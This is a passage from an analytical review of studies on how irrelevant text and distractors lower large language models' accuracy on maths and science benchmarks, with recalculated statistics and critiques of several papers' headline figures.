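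Next the program adds distractors as nodes off the path. One is the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is set to 4 and unconnected to anything else. Another is the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus, which equals the total of that campus's T&T Supermarkets, its Meat Markets and the Science Park's Zion Markets. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor but never back, so, unlike in GSM-NoOp, the distractors are guaranteed not to change the answer.

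Templates then turn the graph into sentences, and the program shuffles the distractors in among the relevant ones. Because it knows the solution path, it can mark a model's written working as well as the final number. It gives three scores, each all-or-nothing for a given problem:

- Step accuracy requires every equation in the working to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
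- Path accuracy ignores the arithmetic. It requires the working to include every dependency on the path and no unnecessary quantity.
- Answer accuracy requires only the right final number. The answer is always between 0 and 4, so guessing succeeds about one time in five.

Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as a looser version of step accuracy, which implies that a solution that calculates an unnecessary quantity fails both. If so, a model that calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets, doesn't use it and correctly answers 1 would get credit only for its answer. A fall in step accuracy can therefore mean that the model calculated more unnecessary quantities, even if it still reached the right answer.

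### Six models at two to five steps

The main experiment covered Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. The problems had 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems in each condition. The models received five worked examples and a background passage listing which quantities depended on which. Every problem had at least one distractor, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more distractors but not accuracy without any.

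Step accuracy fell substantially. The table shows the two results that Yang and colleagues give in figures, both for five-step problems, with the three measures of distraction added.

| Model | 1 distractor | 15 distractors | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 24 points | 56% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 24 points | 92% | −2.8 |

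To compare reasoning depths, they described the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means that errors increase faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. GPT-4.1 had similar δ values but made more errors even with few distractors. They concluded that reasoning depth determines how sensitive a model is to distractors, while the model's capacity determines its error rate when distractors are few. If that is right, a better model makes fewer errors to begin with but resists additional distractors no better than a weaker one.

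The exponents do not fit the step accuracies in the table. Grok-3-Beta's step error rose from 57% with 1 distractor to 81% with 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 over that range, giving an impossible 215%. Yang and colleagues do not state which score they fitted. It is more likely to be answer accuracy, since their chart shows it between roughly 60% and 90% for Grok-3-Beta, and a fall from 90% to 62% would give an exponent of 0.49.

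If they did fit answer accuracy, the claim about depth also holds in log-odds, because an error rate that starts at least as high and grows by a larger factor must also shift more in log-odds. But the claim would then rest on a different score from the one in their headline figures, and they show the scores at other depths only as curves on a chart.

Whether capacity affects only the starting error depends on how distractibility is measured. Both models lose 24 points, and the exponents implied by their step errors are close (0.13 and 0.10), which is consistent with equal sensitivity. But in relative terms and in log-odds, GPT-4.1 is much more distractible than Grok-3-Beta at the same depth, so capacity seems to affect more than the starting error.

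With only 100 problems per condition, the results don't firmly support either reading. The 95% margin of error on Grok-3-Beta's 24-point drop is about 12 points either way. GPT-4.1's final score comes from two correct solutions, and three more would have changed its log-odds shift from −2.8 to −1.9. The models are also at least a year and a half old, and Yang and colleagues left a full comparison of reasoning models to later work.

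### Training on distractors

The training experiments used only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, but they had far more test problems and a condition without distractors. Yang and colleagues first trained the model on problems of 2 to 7 steps and tested it on problems of up to 22. Accuracy fell sharply once problems were longer than those in training. (An appendix gives the training range for what appears to be the same experiment as 2 to 15.) When they extended the training range to 15 steps, accuracy still fell, but only at longer problem lengths. A model trained on problems with distractors had a step accuracy of 73.2% on problems of up to 15 steps, 33.3% at 16 steps and 6.3% at 22.

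The clearest result comes from comparing two versions of the model, one trained on clean problems and the other trained with many distractors. On problems of 2 to 15 steps without distractors, they scored 82.0% and 82.3% respectively. On problems with distractors, the first fell to 35.9% and the second only to 78.0%, log-odds shifts of −2.1 and −0.3. Since the two versions were the same size and about equally accurate on clean problems, the difference must come from their training data.

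Training with weaker distractors worked less well. The versions trained with light and medium distractors scored only 67% and 69% on clean problems within the trained range. On longer problems with distractors, they scored about 7%, compared with 13.2% for the version trained without distractors. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that hard distractors are the best training material. But they report only one result for each kind of training, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

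It is harder to tell whether the gain carries over to longer problems, because the number of distractors changed with depth. The program caps the size of the graph, so a longer solution path leaves less room for distractors. At two steps, the light test level allowed up to 2 distractors and the hard level had 5 or more. At 16 or more steps, the light level had none and the hard level had 2 or more. The next table compares step accuracy at the two levels, within and beyond the trained range.

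| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, light to hard | Log-odds shift | 16–22 steps, light to hard | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 67.2% to 60.6% | −0.29 | 8.1% to 5.3% | −0.46 |
| Medium | 68.1% to 63.1% | −0.22 | 8.7% to 4.6% | −0.69 |
| Hard | 78.4% to 76.3% | −0.12 | 22.7% to 14.6% | −0.54 |
| Mixed | 74.7% to 69.9% | −0.24 | 17.7% to 11.3% | −0.53 |

All four versions have a larger log-odds shift on the longer problems, even though the hard level adds fewer distractors there. The version trained on hard distractors lost almost no accuracy to them on problems of the lengths it was trained on, but it still lost 8 points on longer ones, so a test on familiar lengths would have overstated its robustness. However, the gap between the two shifts is clearly larger than chance only for this version, and pooling problems of 2 to 15 steps may understate the shifts in that range.

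The version trained on clean problems showed the opposite pattern. Distractors lowered its accuracy by 46 points within the trained range but by only 4 beyond it (from 17.1% to 13.2%), and the log-odds shift shrank from −2.1 to −0.3. Part of the reason is that the longer problems had few distractors, and a third of those in the distractor test had none. Measuring how much of the reversal this explains would require a test that holds the number of distractors fixed.

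Yang and colleagues also tried using more computation when the model answers. In their guided search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a second model (a process reward model) scores them, and the search continues from the best. The second model was trained on solutions labelled with their first error. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, the search raised the hard-trained version's score from 18.6% to 24.2%. The medium-trained version gained the most, 6.3 points, from a starting score of only 7.2%. Gains within the trained range were smaller, between 0.5 and 4.3 points. They report no results for the search on problems without distractors, so it may have caught ordinary arithmetic mistakes without making the model harder to distract.

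### Games with hidden information

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a benchmark of 474 small games in which a program hides something and the model has to find it by asking questions. In a very simple game, the hidden item is a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd or greater than 2 before submitting an answer. Each game has five difficulty levels, which mostly differ in how many possibilities the model has to search through. Fan and colleagues removed games that trial models almost always or almost never solved, which reduces floor and ceiling effects.

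In one test, they retold the same games as stories. For example, the nodes of a graph might become patients in a network of contacts. The setting has no bearing on the answer, but it is not quite irrelevant context, because the story replaces the abstract wording instead of adding to it. The table gives the success rate on the plain version and, in brackets, the points lost in the story version.

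| Difficulty | Claude-4.5 | Gemini-3.1-pro | Gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% (1.3) | 81.3% (3.0) | 74.7% (7.3) |
| 2 | 76.2% (0.8) | 76.5% (5.4) | 67.5% (6.4) |
| 3 | 73.2% (3.8) | 72.5% (5.2) | 63.5% (6.3) |
| 4 | 69.8% (3.2) | 72.8% (5.3) | 62.5% (8.1) |
| 5 | 67.1% (2.7) | 67.9% (6.5) | 59.3% (6.5) |

Claude-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-pro can be compared fairly because their plain scores are so close. Claude-4.5 loses less at every level, and about half as much on average. From the easiest level to the hardest, the log-odds shift goes from −0.08 to −0.12 for Claude-4.5, from −0.19 to −0.29 for Gemini-3.1-pro, and from −0.35 to −0.26 for Gemini-2.5-flash. With 474 games per level, these changes are too small to establish a trend. They are consistent with an advantage that persists as the games get harder, although Claude-4.5 solves two thirds of the games even at the hardest level.

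A separate test did add irrelevant text to both the rules and the program's replies. Claude-4.5 was not among the four models tested. GPT-5.4 lost 6.3 points, Gemini-3.1-pro 3.9, Qwen3-max 3.3 and DeepSeek-3.2 only 1.3. Gemini-3.1-pro was by far the best at the games, solving 74% without the added text, but its success rate fell more than those of Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-3.2, in both points and log-odds, though each of them solved fewer than half. Fan and colleagues do not break these results down by difficulty.

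Placing the full record of a different, finished game before the new one did not hurt performance. Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate rose from 74.2% to 77.5%. Old material with a clear boundary seems easier to ignore than irrelevant text mixed in with evidence for the current game. Some failures in these games have little to do with reasoning. Gemini-3.1-pro failed 316 times because it broke the required format for questions and answers.

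### Distractors in Bangla word problems

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) built DistractMath-BN by adding distractors to Bangla school math problems from two collections, MGSM and MSVAMP. They used three types of distractor. The first gives a quantity that belongs to another person or place, and this type caused the most errors. The second gives an unneeded property of an object already in the problem, such as its weight when the question is about a count. The third describes an event with no net effect, such as a planned purchase that is then cancelled.

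Reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points. Among standard models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost the most, falling 41 points from 53.7% to 13.0%. But it was already weak without distractors, and the advantage of reasoning looks smaller when compared with a stronger standard model, Gemma 3 12B. The last row of the table shows Gemma 3 12B after training with a method called DAGGER.

| Model | MGSM, clean to distracted | Log-odds shift | MSVAMP, clean to distracted | Log-odds shift |
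|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (standard) | 76.8% to 54.3% | −1.02 | 72.3% to 48.7% | −1.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 82.8% to 62.9% | −1.04 | 78.2% to 63.1% | −0.74 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0% to 70.5% | −1.12 | 81.1% to 66.9% | −0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B (DAGGER) | 78.4% to 64.0% | −0.71 | 78.8% to 66.8% | −0.61 |

On MSVAMP, the reasoning models are more robust than standard Gemma in both accuracy points lost and log-odds shift. On MGSM, they lose fewer points, but their log-odds shifts are no smaller, so they may only appear more robust because their clean accuracy is higher. The models come from different families, so the differences cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

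DAGGER reverses GSM-DC, which turns a graph into a word problem. A DAGGER model reads a word problem and writes a graph that marks each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A separate program then calculates the answer from the graph. Al Nazi and colleagues added no distractors to the training problems, which contained an average of 0.21 naturally occurring ones, compared with 2.7 in the test problems. The method still reduced the accuracy Gemma lost to distractors, and it used about a ninth as many tokens as the reasoning models. Retraining the 12-billion-parameter model without the distractor labels lowered its accuracy by 5 points on MSVAMP problems with distractors but hardly changed it on clean ones. The method worked better for larger models, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma trained with it still lost 23 to 27 points.

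Unlike those in GSM-DC, the distractors in DistractMath-BN are not guaranteed to be irrelevant. GPT-4.1 and one Bangla-speaking reviewer approved about 98% of the altered problems, whereas the strict check in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* passed only about 12% of a different set. Some of the losses could therefore come from ambiguous wording. Al Nazi and colleagues also do not compare losses on easier and harder problems.

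Changing a problem's language could help separate the two senses of difficulty, because it can change how hard the problem is for a model without changing the number of steps. *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested five models on problems from Bangladeshi school materials. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did best, with at least 80% correct in each of three school grades, but irrelevant information added to the problems easily misled both. Their accuracy was at least 6.5% higher on English translations of the problems. A test could therefore add the same distractors to the Bangla and English versions.

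### What generated problems leave out

A generator like GSM-DC's can supply unlimited new problems, which a model cannot have memorised, and can identify the step where a solution went wrong. But each added distractor also lengthens the prompt, so separating the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length would require a control that replaces the distractors with neutral padding.

Harder problems in GSM-DC have more steps, but each step is still a simple sum. A solver can also identify the relevant information mechanically, by tracing the arrows back from the question and ignoring everything else. Deciding whether a contract clause matters to a legal question, by contrast, requires knowledge of the law, which GSM-DC's arithmetic problems cannot test.

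The versions of Llama that learned to resist distractors were trained on the same sentence templates used in the test. They may have learned to recognise how GSM-DC phrases its distractors, or learned a routine for tracing dependencies, and neither would necessarily help them ignore a misleading search result.

Generated problems could still support a fairer comparison of models than any of these studies made. An experimenter could lengthen the clean problems for each model until it solved half of them, then add the same number of distractors for every model. All models would then start at log-odds of zero, far from the floor and the ceiling, so a smaller shift for a stronger model would be hard to attribute to an easier task.

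## Standard benchmarks with irrelevant text added

GSM-DC problems get harder only by getting longer. Three studies from 2026 instead added irrelevant text to benchmarks that developers use to compare models, including Olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science. The researchers had less control over difficulty, but they could test the effect of irrelevant text on questions that strong models still get wrong.

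### Olympiad problems after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on IMOAnswerBench (400 Olympiad-level maths problems with short answers) and GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). The models attempted each problem alone and then again after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data. The table shows accuracy in both conditions and, in brackets, the change in the average number of reasoning tokens.

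| Model | Olympiad problems, alone to after Shakespeare | Science questions, alone to after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% to 67.8% (−43%) | 85.1% to 82.1% (−44%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% to 67.0% (−32%) | 84.1% to 82.6% (−44%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% to 64.0% (−51%) | 78.3% to 57.6% (−66%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% to 80.3% (−14%) | 89.6% to 89.6% (−16%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% to 70.8% (−21%) | 81.6% to 78.0% (−31%) |

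With 400 problems and apparently one run of each, any single model could lose 3 or 4 points by chance. However, all five models lost accuracy on the Olympiad problems, and gpt-oss-120b's loss of 21 points on the science questions is far too large to be chance. The topic of the added text hardly mattered. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare plays with Olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the scores of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B changed by no more than half a point.

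They also placed each problem after an unrelated problem that the model had already answered in the same conversation. This usually did less harm on the Olympiad problems. When Gemini 3 Flash had to solve two unrelated problems in one reply, its accuracy on the Olympiad problems fell to 67.0%. This drop doesn't measure distraction by irrelevant context, because both problems were part of the task.

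According to the abstract, reasoning became up to 74% shorter. That figure comes from Gemini 3 Flash on the science questions after one unrelated exchange, where its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Evidently, a model can drop much of its reasoning on some questions with little loss of accuracy.

Most of the reasoning that disappeared was answer-checking. Qwen3-32B, an older model, was tested on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It reached its first candidate answer after an average of 797 tokens without the plays and 698 with them, while the text after that answer became 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues found no sign of confusion in the model's text. It sometimes noted that the plays were irrelevant and then continued with the problem.

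A resampling test showed that the plays themselves could cut the checking short. Rodionov and colleagues took chains of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with Shakespeare in the prompt, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones, varying only the amount of Shakespeare. The model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the plays added, the share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "but" fell from 46% to 20%. Gemma 4 31B, however, stopped equally often with and without the plays, though it stopped sooner after an unrelated exchange.

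The plays also raised the model's stated confidence in identical reasoning. When asked how likely its partial solution was to be correct, Qwen3-32B chose the highest category for 41% of these chains without the plays and for 85% of the same chains with 16,000 tokens of the plays. A supervisor reading the reasoning would see a sensible-looking solution, a correct remark that the plays were irrelevant, and a high confidence rating.

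Telling the models to check everything again recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers inserted this instruction at the end of reasoning the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the Olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% even with the plays removed, well below its original 74.5%.

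### Which problems suffered most

To test whether difficulty mattered, Rodionov and colleagues chose 30 of the Olympiad problems and ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b 50 times on each, with and without the plays. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by each model's accuracy without the plays, so difficulty here is relative to the model. Adding the plays lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems.

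Regression to the mean would exaggerate the loss on easy problems and shrink it on hard ones, so it can't explain this pattern. Fifty runs per problem also leave little noise.

The choice of scale could explain this pattern, however. If adding Shakespeare's plays lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every problem, accuracy would fall from 95% to 92% on an easy problem, from 50% to 38% on a medium one and from 20% to 13% on a hard one, which is similar to the experiment's results. The experiment does show that a test made of easy problems would miss most of the wrong answers that the plays cause, but not that the plays lower the log-odds more on hard problems. Thirty hand-picked problems are a small sample for either conclusion.

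### Olmo 3 at different stages of training

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, released versions from several stages of post-training, so Rodionov and colleagues could look for the stage at which the shortening begins. The reasoning versions come from three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones; and reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 alone and after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare or of unrelated conversation, with log-odds shifts in brackets.

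| Version | Alone | After Shakespeare | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 91.2% | 89.8% (−0.16) | 90.5% (−0.08) |
| Reasoning, after SFT | 94.5% | 91.4% (−0.48) | 89.1% (−0.74) |
| Reasoning, after DPO | 93.5% | 91.0% (−0.35) | 88.7% (−0.61) |
| Reasoning, final | 95.2% | 93.2% (−0.37) | 92.2% (−0.52) |

All three reasoning versions wrote less when the prompt contained irrelevant text, while the Instruct version wrote slightly more. The reasoning versions were more accurate than the Instruct version on the clean problems, but they lost more accuracy when irrelevant text was added. After 32,000 tokens of conversation, the reasoning versions from the SFT and DPO stages scored below the Instruct version. The final reasoning version scored above it in every condition. With 500 problems and scores above 88%, the differences between the stages of reasoning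 training could be due to chance.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Irrelevant text can also change many individual answers without changing the average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", before questions from the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects). The eight models ran without reasoning or, where that was impossible, at the lowest reasoning setting. Each model answered every question 20 times alone and 20 times with made-up words, twice with each of ten different texts.

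For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted accuracy without the made-up words from accuracy with them. They then calculated two measures:

- Instability is the average size of this change across all questions, ignoring its sign.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 40% on five of them, raises it from 40% to 90% on another five and doesn't affect the rest. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 5 points. Worst-tail degradation is 25 points, because five of the ten worst-affected questions lost 50 points each and the other five lost nothing.

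Chance alone would make both measures positive, since two sets of 20 runs seldom match exactly and the worst tenth of questions will include those whose scores fell most by chance. The researchers estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing simulated conditions from the clean runs, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 10.6 points of the raw 20.6-point worst-tail figure to chance.

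The corrected results for two OpenAI models, both without reasoning, are below.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4: clean accuracy | Average change | Worst-tail loss | GPT-5.5: clean accuracy | Average change | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 26.2 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.1% | −0.8 | 21.7 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.5% | −1.5 | 18.8 | 12.9% | 0.0 | 4.3 |
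| SimpleQA Verified | 31.0% | +0.4 | 7.4 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 11.0 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than a point on every benchmark, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by between 4 and 12 points. Some other models had much larger drops on their worst tenth. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by 3.0 points on average but by 53.2 points on the worst tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 8.5 points, while its accuracy on the worst tenth fell by 21.5 points.

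The two OpenAI models are especially useful to compare because their clean accuracies are within 1.4 points of each other on three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 has the smaller worst-tail loss on all three. Its advantage is 16.2 points on MMLU-Pro, where both models fail about one question in five, and nearly as large, at 14.5 points, on Humanity's Last Exam, where they fail almost nine in ten. The difference is clearly beyond chance on those two benchmarks, but not on GPQA-Diamond. This is some evidence that a newer model's robustness can extend to hard questions. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison can't show which changes helped.

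Adding made-up words hurt GPT-5.4 on some questions and helped it on others. It computed 22/2 + 9 correctly without the words, but with them it added 11 and 9 to get 19. When asked which vowel in a list lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it correctly chose E with the words, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel. Among MMLU-Pro questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points, calculation errors accounted for 62% of the new mistakes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found a similar mixture in conversations, where neutralising a model's own earlier replies raised scores by 2.7 points on average but made some runs worse.

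### Uncertain questions changed more

Zhang and colleagues then examined which questions the made-up words affected. They measured GPT-5.4's baseline uncertainty on a question as s(1 − s), where s is its accuracy on that question without the made-up words. This uncertainty is highest when accuracy is 50% and zero when accuracy is 0% or 100%.

Uncertainty and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.21 on the log-odds scale when each was calculated from separate runs. Measurement noise limited the highest observable correlation to about 0.43, so the true relationship is probably stronger than 0.21 suggests. An earlier estimate of 0.66 used the same clean runs for both quantities, which inflated the correlation through mathematical coupling. Uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

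The correlation was the same on the probability and log-odds scales. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a model whose log-odds shift by the same amount on every question, and got correlations between −0.02 and 0.04. The real data therefore contradict the simplest assumption, that a distractor does equal harm in log-odds on every question. They fit better with the idea that irrelevant text moves uncertain answers further. The made-up words don't favour any answer, which may be why they raise accuracy as often as they lower it.

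The result is about questions at the edge of a model's ability, which are not necessarily the hardest ones. A question that GPT-5.4 always gets wrong has zero uncertainty by this measure.

The affected questions also differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, although each model's changes were fairly repeatable across its own runs. By contrast, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that different models were robust on similar sets of maths problems, but it tested rewritten problems, and only a few of them.

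### Reasoning effort, post-training and the floor

Reasoning reduced instability but did not remove it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures compared with no reasoning, and raised clean accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%. Increasing effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further. At high effort, most calculation errors were gone, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

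GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, but prompting it to think step by step had a similar effect. Its worst-tail loss fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA Verified (11.8 to 7.6), which mostly tests factual recall, and very small on Humanity's Last Exam (5.4 to 4.8).

That last result is weak evidence about hard questions because GPT-4.1 answers only 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Even if the made-up words made every correct answer wrong, average accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions could fall by at most 38 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that low instability on this benchmark can reflect a floor effect. This effect matters much less when comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, because their clean accuracy is similar.

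Post-training often made models less stable. In Olmo 3's Instruct version, tested on the older MMLU benchmark, instability emerged during pretraining as accuracy improved. SFT then changed accuracy only modestly but increased instability substantially, and DPO increased both. The pattern recurred in two other models:

| Model | Clean accuracy, before to after post-training | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
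|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% to 73.8% | 3.7 to 6.3 | 13.7 to 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% to 78.5% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 24.5 to 40.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B is the cleaner comparison because its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers measured the probability each model gave the correct option, without letting it write anything first. Post-training can push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that a small internal change flips an answer completely. Some of the extra instability may therefore reflect overconfidence rather than greater sensitivity to the added text.

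The mixture of training data also seems to matter. Two versions of Olmo 3 started from the same partly trained model and reached similar accuracy. The version trained further on question answering and general text had a worst-tail loss of 20.0 points, compared with 16.1 points for the version trained further on mathematics and code.

### Unrelated text and hard negatives

Shakespeare and made-up words are easy to recognise as irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench to compare such easily recognised material with hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that resemble the question or useful evidence. The benchmark has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, covering document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of software tools. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a hard negative. The original datasets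 supplied the hard negatives for the document questions. For most of the others, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long passages on the question's topic that were meant to have no bearing on the answer.

The next table gives scores for two of the seven reasoning models. MuSiQue and MultiHop-RAG require a model to combine facts from several documents, BBEH-Mini contains logic puzzles, and AIME25 is a 2025 maths competition.

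| Benchmark | Gemini-2.5-Pro: clean | Random documents | Hard negatives | DeepSeek-R1: clean | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 35.2 | 55.3 | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |

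Gemini-2.5-Pro scores nearly the same on MuSiQue and AIME25 without distractors, but hard negatives lower its score by 50 points on MuSiQue and by fewer than 5 on AIME25. The kind of distractor is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the reasoning, since competition maths is presumably the harder task. On MuSiQue, the model has to find evidence in documents, and a hard negative competes with that evidence. An AIME problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can ignore a passage about related mathematics.

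DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern, losing 35 points on AIME25 and 13 on MuSiQue, so which benchmark has the larger loss depends on the model. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's loss there is little more than one problem.

A small study from November 2026, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of resemblance and length more carefully. It tested five open models with at most 3 billion parameters on finding a statement in a long text. Four of them stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and one of the four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so with up to 32,000. When statements worded like the target replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Larger models may behave differently, but the result supports the view that competing material does more harm than length.

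### Reading the 80% headline

In *Lost in the Noise*, the largest drop, 80%, was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, had its average score fall by 38% with hard negatives. The abstract reports the drop of up to 80% as a result for "state-of-the-art" models, and the introduction names Gemini-2.5-Pro as one of them.

The averages are harmonic means (11 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the 11 scores), so one very low score can pull them down sharply. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a simulated retail-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that 0.8 accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. The model's harmonic mean fell 81%, from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same scores had a smaller but still large drop of 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average fell 29%.

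Most of the scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k set to 8 where the original benchmark didn't specify it. This can hide the effect of a distractor. If a distractor lowers a model's success rate on a question from 80% to 40% per attempt, its pass@8 falls only from almost 100% to 98%.

Some of the hard negatives may have been relevant. The automatic filter removed only 2.7% of the questions, whereas the strict check in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected most of the distractors it examined. The filter may also have been poorly suited to the hard negatives, because its published prompts describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option, and the hard negatives are long passages.

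In *Lost in the Noise*, random documents lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, only from 94.0 to 90.0 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 87.0 for DeepSeek-R1. Hard negatives lowered them to 60.5 and 33.7. The paper wrongly cites these larger falls as evidence that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned.

### Prompting and training against distraction

Warnings and instructions helped little in the two studies that tried them. Rodionov and colleagues used a long prompt to tell models to reason with the greatest possible effort. When Shakespeare's plays preceded the Olympiad problems, this prompt raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 2 points for gpt-oss-120b. The models' reasoning was still much shorter than it was without the plays.

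Fine-tuning restored the length of the model's reasoning but did not make it more resistant to irrelevant text. Rodionov and colleagues further trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 on a tenth of its original data, with Shakespeare or unrelated conversations added to most of the examples. When 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded a problem, the retrained model wrote almost as much as it did on clean problems. Its accuracy on problems with the added Shakespeare rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, but its accuracy on clean problems also rose, from 94.5% to 96.1%. The log-odds shift between clean problems and those with Shakespeare was −0.48 before the extra training and −0.49 after it. Shorter reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

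*Lost in the Noise* tested more methods, including a new one called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer. With RARE, it must also write out the useful information it found, and it earns a further reward if a judge model classifies this as matching a reference. The next table gives harmonic mean scores with hard negatives.

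| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer, plus RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models a good deal, mostly through the ordinary reward. RARE added about 2 points to each model's score. The largest gain the paper reports for the two Qwen models is 55%, for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this seems to be a miscalculation. The table lists an average of 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, which makes the gain 25%.

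Training with RARE also improved scores on clean questions, so part of the gain may come from greater general ability. We can't tell how much less distractible the models became without each model's clean scores.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered both Qwen models' scores in these tests, but it can help models resist irrelevant text. In a test described in the report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a base model, irrelevant documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. Training on question-and-answer examples that included irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. Those examples resembled the test, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of task.

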